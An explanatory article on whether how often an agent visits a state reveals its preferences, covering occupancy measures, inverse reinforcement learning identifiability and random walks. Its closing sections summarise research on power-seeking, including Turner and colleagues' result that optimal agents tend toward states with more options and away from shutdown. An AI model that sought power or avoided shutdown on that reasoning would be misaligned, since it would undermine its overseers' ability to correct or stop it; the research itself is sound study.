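# Does how often an agent visits a state reveal what it prefers?

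## What are visitation frequency and preference?

Visitation frequency is the share of time an agent (a person, an animal, a robot, a piece of software) spends in a given situation. Preference is a ranking of outcomes that guides what the agent chooses. Researchers in several fields can observe where an agent goes and want to know what it prefers. Ecologists follow animals between habitats, economists study purchases, and computer scientists fit models of goals to the routes of taxi drivers. It seems easy to infer preferences from visits, since an agent that is free to move will presumably go where it wants to be.

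Inferring preference from visitation frequency can go wrong. A commuter spends an hour a day on a train platform because it is on the way to work, and they want the job or the wage. Somebody who knew only the hours would rank the platform among the commuter's favourite places, well above the theatre or the beach, because time is scarce and nobody forced the commuter to stand there.

Surveys of time use show the same mismatch. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) reports on 909 employed women in Texas who split the previous day into episodes and rated their feelings in each. Net affect is the average of three positive feelings minus the average of six negative ones, each rated from 0 to 6. The morning commute had the lowest net affect of nineteen activities, at 2.09, and intimate relations had the highest, at 4.83. Yet the women spent an average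 of 0.47 hours a day on the morning commute, about twice the 0.23 hours they spent on intimate relations. Work took 6.89 hours and had the second-lowest net affect. Feelings are not preferences, and these women may well have preferred, all things considered, a day with a job and a commute in it. But the hours alone don't show that they commuted for the sake of the job.

Behaviour can reveal that people dislike waiting if the observer looks at something other than how long they wait. In *Back to Edgeworth?*, Krekel and MacKerron (2023) used a phone app to ask 30,936 UK residents at random moments how happy they felt and what they were doing. From the links between happiness, activity and income, they estimated that an hour of waiting during a commute was equivalent to losing £17.20 ($21.50), relative to spending the hour on something else. They compare this with a field experiment on the ride-hailing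 app Lyft, which varied the waiting times and prices offered to users and produced an estimate of about $19 an hour. The Lyft users' choices revealed that they would pay to wait less, which a count of the minutes they spent waiting would not have shown.

### The model

The usual way to make the question exact is to use a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that moves from situation to situation in steps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) set out its standard parts in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state for every state and action. For the commuter, they include the timetable and track layout. The *policy*, which the agent determines, gives the probability of each action in each state.

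A *reward function* r attaches a number to each state and action, and the modelled agent tries to make the total large. Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks a reward that arrives t steps from now to γᵗ times its size. The discounted total is the *return*:

return = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. A platform may have a low reward but a fairly high value because of what comes after it. An agent that looks ahead steers by value, so its movements reflect both what it wants now and what it wants later. Cao and colleagues consider separating the two the fundamental challenge of *inverse reinforcement learning*, the field that infers reward functions from observed behaviour.

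The word "complete" matters in the definition of a state. Kahneman and Krueger found that net affect during a commute rose to the overall average when the commuter had company. So standing on the platform alone and standing there with a friend are different states, and a record that lists only "platform" counts them as one. Similarly, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that nobody simply ranks a cup of coffee against a bottle of beer, because the ranking depends on the time of day, the food and the weather.

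### Three ways to count visits

The long-run state frequency is the share of steps that the agent spends in a state as the period of observation grows. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) calls it the stationary distribution, a term from the theory of Markov chains. If the agent keeps circulating through the same states, the long-run frequency does not depend on where it started.

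The discounted state frequency gives early visits more weight. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, define it as the expected count of visits to a state, with a visit at time t counting γᵗ:

d(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The *occupancy measure* counts states and actions together. In the notation of Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s,

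ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Summing ρ over the actions in a state gives d(s). Summing it over all states and actions gives 1/(1 − γ), as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves. At every step the agent is in some state and takes some action, so the total is 1 + γ + γ² and so on. Some authors multiply by 1 − γ to make the entries sum to one. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this and interprets the result as relative frequencies of visits, discounted by how far in the future they occur.

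State counts leave out the agent's actions, which the occupancy measure includes. If a staircase and a lift both lead to the platform, a commuter may spend the same time in each place whichever they take, and in that case only a count that includes actions can distinguish the two policies. Ho and Ermon cite a result that dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy, and that no other policy has the same occupancy measure. For states the agent never visits, the division is zero by zero, so the visits don't show what the agent would do there. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* uses an arbitrary rule for those states.

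Occupancy matters for the study of preference because expected return depends on behaviour through occupancy alone. The return adds up rewards moment by moment. Grouping the same terms by state and action instead gives

expected return = Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

An agent's expected return is the sum, over all states, of how often it visits each state times that state's reward. The sum is linear in reward, so doubling one state's reward doubles that state's contribution and leaves the others unchanged. Discounting is optional, and *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the same sum without it for episodes of fixed length.

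A two-state example shows this in numbers. The commuter starts on the platform and always moves from there to the office. From the office, the commuter returns to the platform with probability one half and otherwise stays. The platform has a reward of −1, the office has a reward of 2, and γ is 0.5. P and O are the discounted visits to the platform and the office. The platform gets one visit at the start, plus half of the office visits one step later, discounted by half, so P = 1 + 0.25 O. The office gets every platform visit and half of its own visits one step later, also discounted by half, so O = 0.5 P + 0.25 O. The solution is P = 1.2 and O = 0.8, which add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 2. The expected return is 1.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. Adding the expected discounted rewards step by step (−1, then 1, then 0.125, then about 0.156) approaches the same total.

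Which state an agent visits "most" can depend on how visits are counted, so an observer who makes such a claim has to specify the count. In the example, the platform accounts for 60 per cent of the discounted visits but only a third of the time in the long run, because discounting gives more weight to early steps and the commuter begins on the platform.

### A map with five places

A slightly larger example distinguishes more clearly between how often an agent visits a state and how much it prefers that state. A hallway H connects to two rooms, B and C, and to a corridor K, which leads to a third room, A. At each step, the agent must move to an adjacent location.

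Let the agent want only A: each step in A carries a reward of 1, and every other place carries 0. From H it walks to K and then to A. Since it cannot stay in A, and A has a single door, it steps back into K and at once returns. From then on it alternates between K and A for ever. With γ at 0.9 and a start in H, the numbers are these:

| Place | Reward | Value | Discounted visits | Long-run share of time |
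|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.26 | 4.26 | one half |
| K | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 | one half |
| H | 0 | 4.26 | 1.00 | none |
| B | 0 | 3.84 | 0 | none |
| C | 0 | 3.84 | 0 | none |

The agent spends half its time in the corridor, K, which it does not care about. The discounted count of visits is even higher for K than for A, the room the agent wants. The return is still correct, 4.26 discounted visits to A at a reward of 1 each, because the visits to K are multiplied by a reward of zero. But an observer sees only the visits, not the rewards, and an agent that wanted only the corridor could produce exactly the same record, since it too would have to leave the corridor before it could enter it again.

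The corridor's lead does not depend on how strongly the agent wants A. Liu and Li state that the discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states, including itself. The only way into A is through K, so an agent that starts in H can never give A more than 0.9 times as many discounted visits as K, whatever the reward function.

### What "preference" may mean

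K and B have equal rewards, so in one sense the agent does not prefer K to B. But K has a higher value, and the agent would rather be in the corridor than in room B. K is an *instrumental state*, one the agent visits because it leads to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a similar ambiguity in economics, where a person's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to keep warm, build a shelter or carve a sculpture.

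The word "preference" is also ambiguous. In ordinary speech, a preference is a mental ranking in which the agent judges one outcome better than another. Dietrich and List (2012) defend this reading for economics in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, where they compare preferences to electrons, which are real although nobody observes them directly. An agent can have a preference of this kind even when no visit or choice could show it. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man who would prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, although he cannot choose whether one does.

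A preference may instead be a disposition to choose that produces different behaviour in different circumstances. The philosopher Guala takes this view in *Preferences* and adds that the disposition depends on beliefs. Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed, so he eats at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent eats there too, because he likes it better. Counting visits would not distinguish the two men, although their preferences differ. On this account, different mechanisms can underlie the disposition, so committees as well as people can have preferences. The view is less radical than defining preference as behaviour, a position with its own history in economics.

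In inverse reinforcement learning, preference usually means a model's reward function, a set of numbers that reproduces the agent's behaviour given an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. This sense of preference is the easiest to calculate with and requires the fewest assumptions about the agent's mind. A person, a mouse and a simple robot that behaved the same way on the five-place map would get the same numbers, which would not show that any of them had a mental ranking. The model also leaves out mistaken beliefs unless somebody builds them in, so a plain version would infer the wrong preferences for Tony.

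### What the inference is for

How much this kind of error matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the answer. One aim is imitation, which does not require knowing the demonstrator's true motives, so long as the inferred ones help the imitator copy the behaviour (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Ho and Ermon's method skips the motives and trains a policy directly to bring its occupancy measure close to the expert's, so visits are the target rather than evidence of preference. But Ho and Ermon warn against copying a finite record exactly, because the imitator would then avoid every state and action that the expert happened not to show.

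It is harder to predict what the agent will do in a new setting. Cao and colleagues trace this concern to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a pattern fitted to the old circumstances misleads in the new ones. Suppose the rules of the five-place map change so that the agent can stay where it is. An agent that wants A will go there and stay, and the share of its time spent in the corridor will drop from one half to zero. An observer who simply copied the old pattern would expect the agent to keep moving back and forth. To predict the change, the observer needs to know that the reward was in A.

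The most ambitious aim is to learn what is good for the agent, in order to help it or to judge a policy that affects it. Even a correct account of preference may not be enough for this. People choose out of concern for others, or from commitment to a tradition or a moral ideal, as well as for their own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on the idea that preference can be strongly linked to both choice and welfare. For example, a commuter who takes a distant job to pay for a parent's care prefers that job and would choose it again, but this doesn't show that the job, let alone the platform, makes the commuter's own life better.

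## How many preferences fit the same visits?

Even if an observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor and has an endless record of a competent agent's visits, many different reward functions fit that record. Theorists have worked out exactly which ones, and these functions can differ even on which room the agent likes.

### From visits to a policy

The division that turns an occupancy measure into a policy also works on raw counts. If an agent has been in the hallway 1,000 times and walked into the corridor 900 of those times, the estimated probability of that action is 0.9. Cao and colleagues show that this ratio converges on the true probability as long as the agent keeps returning to the state. Similar ratios give the dynamics, so the observer could start without a map. The agent in their analysis is *entropy-regularised*, meaning it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.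 It takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. If it can get from any state to any other, it will keep taking every action in every state, so one long record is enough to estimate both the policy and the dynamics.

Agents that move in different directions can have the same state counts. A guard who always walks clockwise through three rooms arranged in a ring spends a third of the time in each room in the long run. So does a guard who always walks anticlockwise, and so does one who chooses a direction by coin toss at every step, though their policies are very different. A discounted count from a known starting room does separate the clockwise and anticlockwise guards. With γ at 0.9, the clockwise guard makes 3.32 discounted visits to the next room clockwise and 2.99 to the other, and the anticlockwise guard's figures are reversed. This difference arises only because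 the guards reach the two rooms in a different order, and it disappears if each guard is equally likely to start in any room.

The loss matters only if the guard cares about something besides location. For example, if the doors are heavier in one direction, the guard's reward depends on the action, and a log of hours per room doesn't show this.

### Matching visits without finding the reward

Several methods in inverse reinforcement learning try to reproduce the expert's visits. They copy behaviour well but don't settle what the expert wants, because they can match the visits without knowing which preferences produced them.

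Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state, such as whether a car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The observer doesn't know the weights w but can estimate the expert's *feature expectations* μ, the expected discounted total of each feature. The expert's expected return is w · μ, the sum of each total times its weight. If each place has its own feature, equal to 1 when the expert is there and 0 otherwise, μ is the list of expected discounted visits to each place.

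Now suppose that an imitator's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. For any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

|w · μ(imitator) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ε

so the imitator earns nearly the same return as the expert. The inequality holds for all such weights at once. Somebody who wants a competent imitator therefore needn't know the weights, and for the same reason somebody who wants to find the weights gets no help from the match. On the five-place map, an imitator that copies the alternation between the corridor K and room A earns 4.26 if the reward is in A and 4.74 if it is in K. In both cases the expert earns exactly the same.

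Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces a candidate reward in each round. It computes the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, finds the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The imitator is a mixture of the collected policies in the right proportions. Abbeel and Ng don't require the expert to be optimal, and they state that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

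They also bound how much data the method needs. For the five-place map with γ at 0.9, their formula shows that about 5,300 recorded runs are enough to come within 1 unit of the expert's return with 95 per cent confidence, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 10. More runs would tighten the guarantee on return but wouldn't necessarily bring the weights closer to the true ones.

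An imitator that mixes policies can match an expert's expected visits while behaving differently. Suppose an expert starts in the hallway H and, each time it is there, tosses a coin to choose between rooms B and C. The imitator could toss a coin once, at the start, and always go to the same room after that. Both have 2.37 expected discounted visits to each room, but anybody watching for a few minutes could tell them apart. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many policies produce the same feature counts, just as many rewards make the same policy optimal.

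"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" addresses this ambiguity by choosing the most random distribution over paths that matches the expert's feature counts. When the dynamics are deterministic, each path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal rewards are equally likely. To fit the reward weights, the algorithm raises a feature's weight if the expert encounters that feature more often than the model predicts, and lowers the weight if the expert encounters it less often. At the best fit the counts agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about return applies.

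Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They treated over 300,000 road segments as states and described each route by 22 counts, including miles on each type of road and the number of left and right turns. On trips held back for testing, the route that the model rated most likely shared on average 78.79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.38 per cent for a model that assumed everybody takes the fastest route.

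This is decent evidence that the fitted weights capture something about how the drivers choose between roads. But the researchers gave the model each trip's endpoint, which it treated as the goal. The model was therefore given most of the explanation for where a taxi went, and a taxi's destination usually reflects the passenger's preference rather than the driver's. The test also used a single road network, where a reward that only reproduces the routes does as well as the true one.

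Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning matches the whole occupancy measure instead of hand-picked features. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the imitator's, and trains the imitator to make them harder to distinguish. An imitator that matches perfectly therefore has the expert's action probabilities wherever the expert goes, and earns the expert's return under every reward on states and actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that the classifier's log-odds for a state-action pair equal the logarithm of the expert's visits divided by the imitator's. At a perfect match, that ratio is 1 everywhere, so the classifier gives every pair a probability of one half, and the log-odds, the only quantity in the method that resembled a reward, are zero for every pair.

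By contrast, f-IRL, a method from Ni and colleagues, returns a reward function. It adjusts a reward on states until an agent trained on that reward matches the expert's state density, which is the distribution of visits over states, ignoring actions. It measures the mismatch with an f-divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. An agent that matches the density exactly earns the same return as the expert under any reward that depends only on the state. For the guard who always walks clockwise, a reward that is equal in all three rooms fits exactly, because an entropy-regularised agent with that reward wanders at random and also spends a third of its time in each room. This fitted reward leaves out any reason the guard had for going clockwise.

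### Any value function will do

Cao and colleagues prove how much freedom remains even when the observer knows the policy exactly. An entropy-regularised agent follows the rule

π(a|s) = exp( [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) − v(s) ] / λ )

Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and v is the value function, which now includes the bonus for randomness. The number λ sets the size of that bonus. As it shrinks towards zero, the agent comes closer to always taking a best action. The rule compares the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows with the value of the present state. Solving it for the reward gives

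r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except v, and the record places no restriction on v. Cao and colleagues prove that for any v, this equation gives the only reward function that makes π the optimal policy and v its value function. Adding the discounted future value back to the reward gives λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Since v(s) is the same for every action available in s, it doesn't affect the choice between them, so π remains optimal whatever v is.

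Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state, which are the values v(s). The same count works on the five-place map, where the number of actions varies by place. There are eight possible moves, three from H, two from K and one from each of A, B and C, so the reward function consists of eight numbers. The policy gives two independent numbers in H, one in K and none elsewhere, which leaves five free numbers, one per place.

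A case with two rooms, X and Y, shows how far apart the candidates can be. The agent stays with probability 0.9 when it is in X and with probability 0.5 when it is in Y, so in the long run it spends five sixths of its time in X. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9. Three choices of v give these rewards:

| Action | v = 0 in both rooms | v = 10 in X, 0 in Y | v = 0 in X, 10 in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | −0.11 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
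| Leave X | −2.30 | 7.70 | −11.30 |
| Stay in Y | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Leave Y | −0.69 | −9.69 | 9.31 |

Every column produces the same policy and therefore the same visits. In the middle column, every action in X has a higher reward than any action in Y. In the last column the reverse is true, yet the agent still spends five sixths of its time in X.

The rewards in the last column are those in the first, plus 10 whenever the agent is in Y and minus 9 on the step before. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 one step ahead is worth 9 now, so the two changes cancel and the agent behaves as it did before.

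This is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole path the additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't change. In the last column of the table, Φ is 0 in X and −10 in Y. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the dynamics. Cao and colleagues add a converse for entropy-regularised agents in a fixed environment, where two rewards yield the same policy only if they differ by shaping.

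Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with essentially the same result in 2002, for models of people choosing repeatedly between options such as jobs. In those models, choices look random because of private shocks to taste that the economist can't observe. Kang proves that, with the usual assumption about the shocks, these models give the same records of behaviour as models in which the agent gets a bonus for randomness. So the observer can't tell from behaviour which explanation of the randomness is right, or which reward the agent has.

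Economists usually deal with this by assuming the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor*, and working out the others from it. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and its reward is set by the cost of a new engine. With an anchor in every state, the policy determines all the remaining rewards, but their values depend heavily on the anchor. Suppose the observer of rooms X and Y assumes that staying has a reward of 0 in both. Then leaving has a reward of −7.49 in X and 5.29 in Y. If the observer assumes instead that leaving has a reward of 0, staying has a reward of 1.43 in X and 0.76 in Y. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Therefore, no record of behaviour could show that the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, and the observer needs to know that reward from another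 source, as a bus company knows the price of an engine.

Algorithms that return a single reward also have to pick one from this family. Cao and colleagues observe that maximum-entropy methods in effect treat v as constant, as in the first column of the table, which assumes that the agent considers only its next reward. IQ-Learn, a method that Kang reviews, penalises large rewards and so settles on a small one. Both are reasonable ways to get a definite output, but neither provides evidence about what the agent wants.

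### The corridor and the room again

On the five-place map, an agent that wants only the corridor K, one that wants only room A, and one that wants nothing in particular can all leave the same record of visits. Alternating between K and A earns the highest possible return in all three cases.

An agent that wants only to be in the corridor (K), or that has no preferences, would produce this record only by luck or through some habit of breaking ties. If only K carries a reward, stepping back into H is as good as stepping into A, because the agent can return to K one step later either way. If all places carry equal rewards, every policy is optimal. The agent never goes back to H, so an observer who assumes that it sometimes takes each of its optimal actions can reject both explanations.

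Skalse and Abate prove that if an optimal agent takes all its optimal actions from time to time, the record of its behavior identifies the full set of optimal policies. Under any other way of breaking ties, the record isn't guaranteed to identify even that set. If an agent's choices may all be ties, a reward of zero everywhere can always explain them.

A little randomness in the agent's behaviour helps the observer narrow down its preferences. Take an entropy-regularised agent that wants only K. From K it would go to H more often than to A, because H has three exits and A has one, and the bonus for randomness makes a place with more exits more valuable. The same is true if all places have equal rewards. So if a noisy agent nearly always turns from K towards A, the observer can rule out both of these rewards, but not the shaped versions of the reward on A.

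Many of those are strange because they reward or penalize particular moves. A natural restriction is that rewards depend only on the place, not on what the agent does there. On the five-place map, this cuts the free numbers from five to two. One is a constant added to every reward, which is harmless. The other matters because it changes the rewards of some places relative to others. Every step on this map leads from the group H and A to the group B, C and K, or back again. Cao and colleagues show that on any map of this kind, adding a number c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the other doesn't affect behaviour.

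If the reward starts at 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, and c is −1 for H and A, then the reward falls to 0 in A and −1 in H, and rises to 1.11 in B, C and K. In every state, the agent acts with the same probabilities as before. But it now gets nothing from A, likes the corridor and the other two rooms equally, and dislikes the hallway. It goes back and forth between K and A because that keeps it out of H. The observer can't tell whether this agent is drawn to the room or is avoiding the hallway, even with unlimited data on a noisy agent and with rewards tied to places.

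Whether the problem arises depends on the map. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can choose between them from the same place, or if a chain of such pairs joins them. If the dynamics are deterministic, an observer can identify rewards on states, up to a constant, exactly when all the states are linked. From H the agent chooses between B, C and K, and from K it chooses between H and A, but no choice links the two groups. If the agent could also stay in A, it could choose between A and K from there, which would link them.

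Kang reaches a similar conclusion about adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method designed to separate the reward from the shaping term automatically. It learns a score made up of a reward part and a difference of potentials, and the reward part is meant to stay correct in other environments. Kang shows that, with deterministic dynamics and perfect training, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which the observer could have got by counting. The reward can be extracted only if it depends only on the state, the transitions connect the states in the right way, and the record covers them. If the dynamics are random, they must meet further conditions, which training can't ensure.

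### What the ambiguity costs

Skalse and Abate show that all the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised agent rank policies the same way in the environment where the reward was inferred. Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking, even for policies that the agent never follows. Liking room A and disliking the hallway are different motives, but they give the same ranking as long as the map stays the same.

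A perfectly optimal agent's behaviour shows at most which policies are best, and generally doesn't reveal how the others rank. Skalse and Abate prove that this limitation exists in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. Noisy choices are more informative because their frequencies indicate how much worse the inferior actions are, but only if the observer has the right model of the noise, as the best case assumes.

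The guarantee about rankings no longer holds when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on where a move ends up as well as where it starts. If an action can lead to several places, the observer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing the agent's behaviour, as long as the expected reward stays the same. The observer can also assign any reward to moves that never happen. On the five-place map the agent can't remain in A, so a penalty of 1,000 for remaining there is consistent with all its behaviour. If the rules change to let it stay, an agent with the penalty will keep walking back to the corridor, while an agent with only a reward on A will remain there.

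Skalse and Abate measure how bad this can get with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. The distance ignores differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping or doubling every reward. If two rewards are a small distance apart, pursuing one is guaranteed to do little harm by the standards of the other. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics change in even one state, however slightly, any given policy fits some pair of rewards whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. This is a worst-case result, and the worst cases may look like the fine of 1,000. An observer can do better by excluding such rewards, but needs grounds other than the visits to do so.

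Changing the discount factor has the same effect, as the example of rooms X and Y shows. Suppose the agent becomes more patient, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.95. Ten units one step ahead are now worth 9.5 instead of 9, so the loan that used to break even leaves the agent better off. Under the rewards in the middle column of the table, the agent's share of time in X rises from 83 to 93 per cent. Under those in the last column, it drops to 58 per cent. More extreme values of v would widen the gap between the two predictions, but no record made at the old discount factor could be used to tell which is right. This sensitivity can also help the observer, since Cao and colleagues prove that records from two sufficiently different environments or discount factors can identify the reward up to a constant.

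## How much do the surroundings decide where an agent goes?

An agent with no preferences still spends much more time in some places than in others. Suppose the agent on the five-place map picks each available move with equal probability at every step. In the long run, it is in the hallway H three times as often as in any one room, because H has three links and each room has one.

A random walker's share of time in a place is that place's number of links divided by the total for all places, provided that every link works in both directions and the walker can get from any place to any other (*Maximal Entropy Random Walk*, 2012). H has three links, the corridor K has two, and A, B and C have one each, for a total of eight. So the walker spends 37.5 per cent of its time in H, 25 per cent in K and 12.5 per cent in each of A, B and C.

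With these shares, the flow into each place equals the flow out of it. From B and C the walker always goes to H, which brings in 12.5 per cent from each. From K it goes to H half the time, which brings in another 12.5 per cent. The total is 37.5 per cent, which is H's share, and the same calculation balances for the other four places.

The map also limits agents that do have preferences. Every step moves the agent between {H, A} and {B, C, K}, so even an agent that loved A and hated everywhere else could spend no more than half its time in A.

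How the observer draws the map matters too. Suppose the observer splits room B into two places, a front half next to H and a back half behind it. The link counts now add up to ten, and B's two halves account for three of them, so a walker that moves at random spends 30 per cent of its time in B instead of 12.5 per cent. Moving at random means choosing with equal probability among the moves on the observer's list, so a different list gives a different pattern of visits.

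### Random moves and random routes

A walker can also be indifferent between whole routes. In a *maximal-entropy random walk*, all paths of a given length between two given endpoints are equally probable. *The various facets of random walk entropy* (2010) explains this property and traces the idea back to the information theorist Claude Shannon. The share of time the walker spends in each place depends on the link matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of linked places and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix's leading eigenvector gives each place a positive number, such that the numbers of a place's neighbours add up to λ times its own number, with the same λ for every place. When these numbers are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the square of a place's number is the share of time the walker spends there.

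For the five-place map, start by giving A the number 1. A's only neighbour is K, so K gets λ. K's neighbours are A and H, so λ² = 1 + H, and H gets λ² − 1. B and C each have H as their only neighbour, so they get (λ² − 1)/λ. Putting all this into the condition for H gives

λ⁴ − 4λ² + 2 = 0

The largest solution is about 1.848. The numbers are then 2.41 for H, 1.85 for K, 1.31 for B and C, and 1 for A. Squaring them and dividing by the total gives the third column of this table:

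| Place | Random at each step | Random over paths | Wants only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 37.5% | 42.7% | 0% |
| K | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A | 12.5% | 7.3% | 50% |
| B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| C | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

The two kinds of indifference differ because some moves open up more routes than others. Take two trips that start and end in the corridor: K to A and back, and K to H and back. An agent that is random at each step takes the first with probability one half, since A has only one exit. It takes the second with probability one sixth, since it can also go from H to B or C. An agent that is random over paths must make the two trips equally likely, so from K it goes to H 71 per cent of the time. It therefore visits A, the room at the end of the corridor, less often than the first agent does, even though it has no preference against A.

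An entropy-regularised agent with equal rewards everywhere falls between the two. If γ is 0, it ignores the future and picks each move with equal probability. As γ approaches 1, it behaves more like the path-random walker. At 0.9 it is already close, spending 42 per cent of its time in H and 8 per cent in A. Even an indifferent agent's visits therefore depend on how far ahead it looks, and an observer who wants to divide another agent's visits by them has to choose which pattern to use. An agent that spends 10 per cent of its time in A seems to avoid the room by one standard and to like it by the other.

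The two walks are identical when every place has the same number of links, as *Maximal entropy random walk in community finding* (2012) notes. The guard's ring of three rooms is such a map. On irregular maps, the walks can differ far more than they do on the five-place map. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, 2008) found that on a lattice with scattered defects, the path-random walker concentrates in the largest nearly spherical region free of defects. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, the same walker can spend nearly all its time at those hubs and their neighbours, according to *Non-Backtracking Centrality Based Random Walk on Networks* (2018).

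### Drift, traps and locked doors

So far the agent has always gone where it meant to go. Now suppose the hallway floor slopes, so half the time the agent slides into the corridor whichever door it picked. If it otherwise moves at random, it spends 40 per cent of its time in K, 30 per cent in H, 20 per cent in A and 5 per cent in each of B and C. It is in A four times as often as in B, though it has no preference between them.

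Slips also take a purposeful agent to places it doesn't want. If the agent that wants only A goes through a wrong door on a fifth of its moves from H and K, it spends 48 per cent of its time in K, 38 per cent in A, 12 per cent in H and about 1 per cent in each of B and C. H and B both have a reward of zero, but the agent is in H ten times as often because one slip from K takes it there, and reaching B takes a second slip.

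Some places are easy to enter and hard to leave. If the door of room B sticks, so that only one in ten attempts to get out succeeds, a random walker's share of time in B rises from 12.5 to 59 per cent. It enters B no more often than C, but each stay lasts ten steps on average. If the door locks for good, B becomes a *terminal state*, which the agent can never leave. Every agent that might slip into B then eventually spends all its time there, including the one that wants only A.

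An agent may also be unable to reach a place. If a wall closes off room A, the agent will never visit it, so zero visits are compatible with any reward for A. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use a similar fact in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* when they swap rewards among states that an agent never visited in training, which doesn't change the rewards it received during training.

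A zero is more informative when the agent could have reached the place. Suppose A has a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and an optimal agent starts in H and heads for A. If B were the only other place with a reward, that reward could be at most 0.9, or the agent would have gone there instead. The observer therefore has to know which places the agent could have reached to interpret a zero.

The starting position matters most when the observer discounts later visits or watches only briefly. With γ at 0.9, a random walker makes 23 per cent of its discounted visits to room A if it starts there and 9 per cent if it starts in B. The timing of observations can also mislead. An agent that starts in H is in H or A at every even-numbered step, so an observer who checks only even-numbered steps will never find it in the corridor. On maps with one-way doors, even the long-run shares of visits can depend on where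 the agent started.

### Places on the way to somewhere else

Agents with preferences also spend much of their time in well-connected places. If each place on the five-place map has its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent maximises its average reward per step by going back and forth along the link whose two ends have the highest combined reward. Three of the four links end in the hallway (H). Over all possible draws, the agent spends half its time in H in 68 per cent of cases and half its time in A in the other 32 per cent.

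This makes time in the hallway poor evidence that the agent likes it there. Before seeing anything, the observer should give each place a 20 per cent chance of having the highest reward. If the agent spends half its time in H, the chance that H has the highest reward rises only to 29 per cent. If it spends half its time in A, the chance for A rises to 47 per cent. The chances differ because more sets of rewards would lead the agent to the hallway than to the room at the end of the corridor.

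*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general results about which places attract agents with many different goals. The paper assumes a finite number of states, rewards that depend only on the state, and an agent that acts optimally. It measures the options at a state by the set of *visit distributions* available there, which are the lists of discounted visits the agent could produce from that state by following a fixed policy.

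In their main example, the agent's first move takes it into a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and it can never go back. The right room has two spots, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room also has two spots, but the agent can stay in only one of them. From that spot it can produce two visit distributions, one by staying put and one by alternating between the spots. From a spot in the right room it can produce three, because it can also move to the other spot and stay there. After shutdown it can produce only one.

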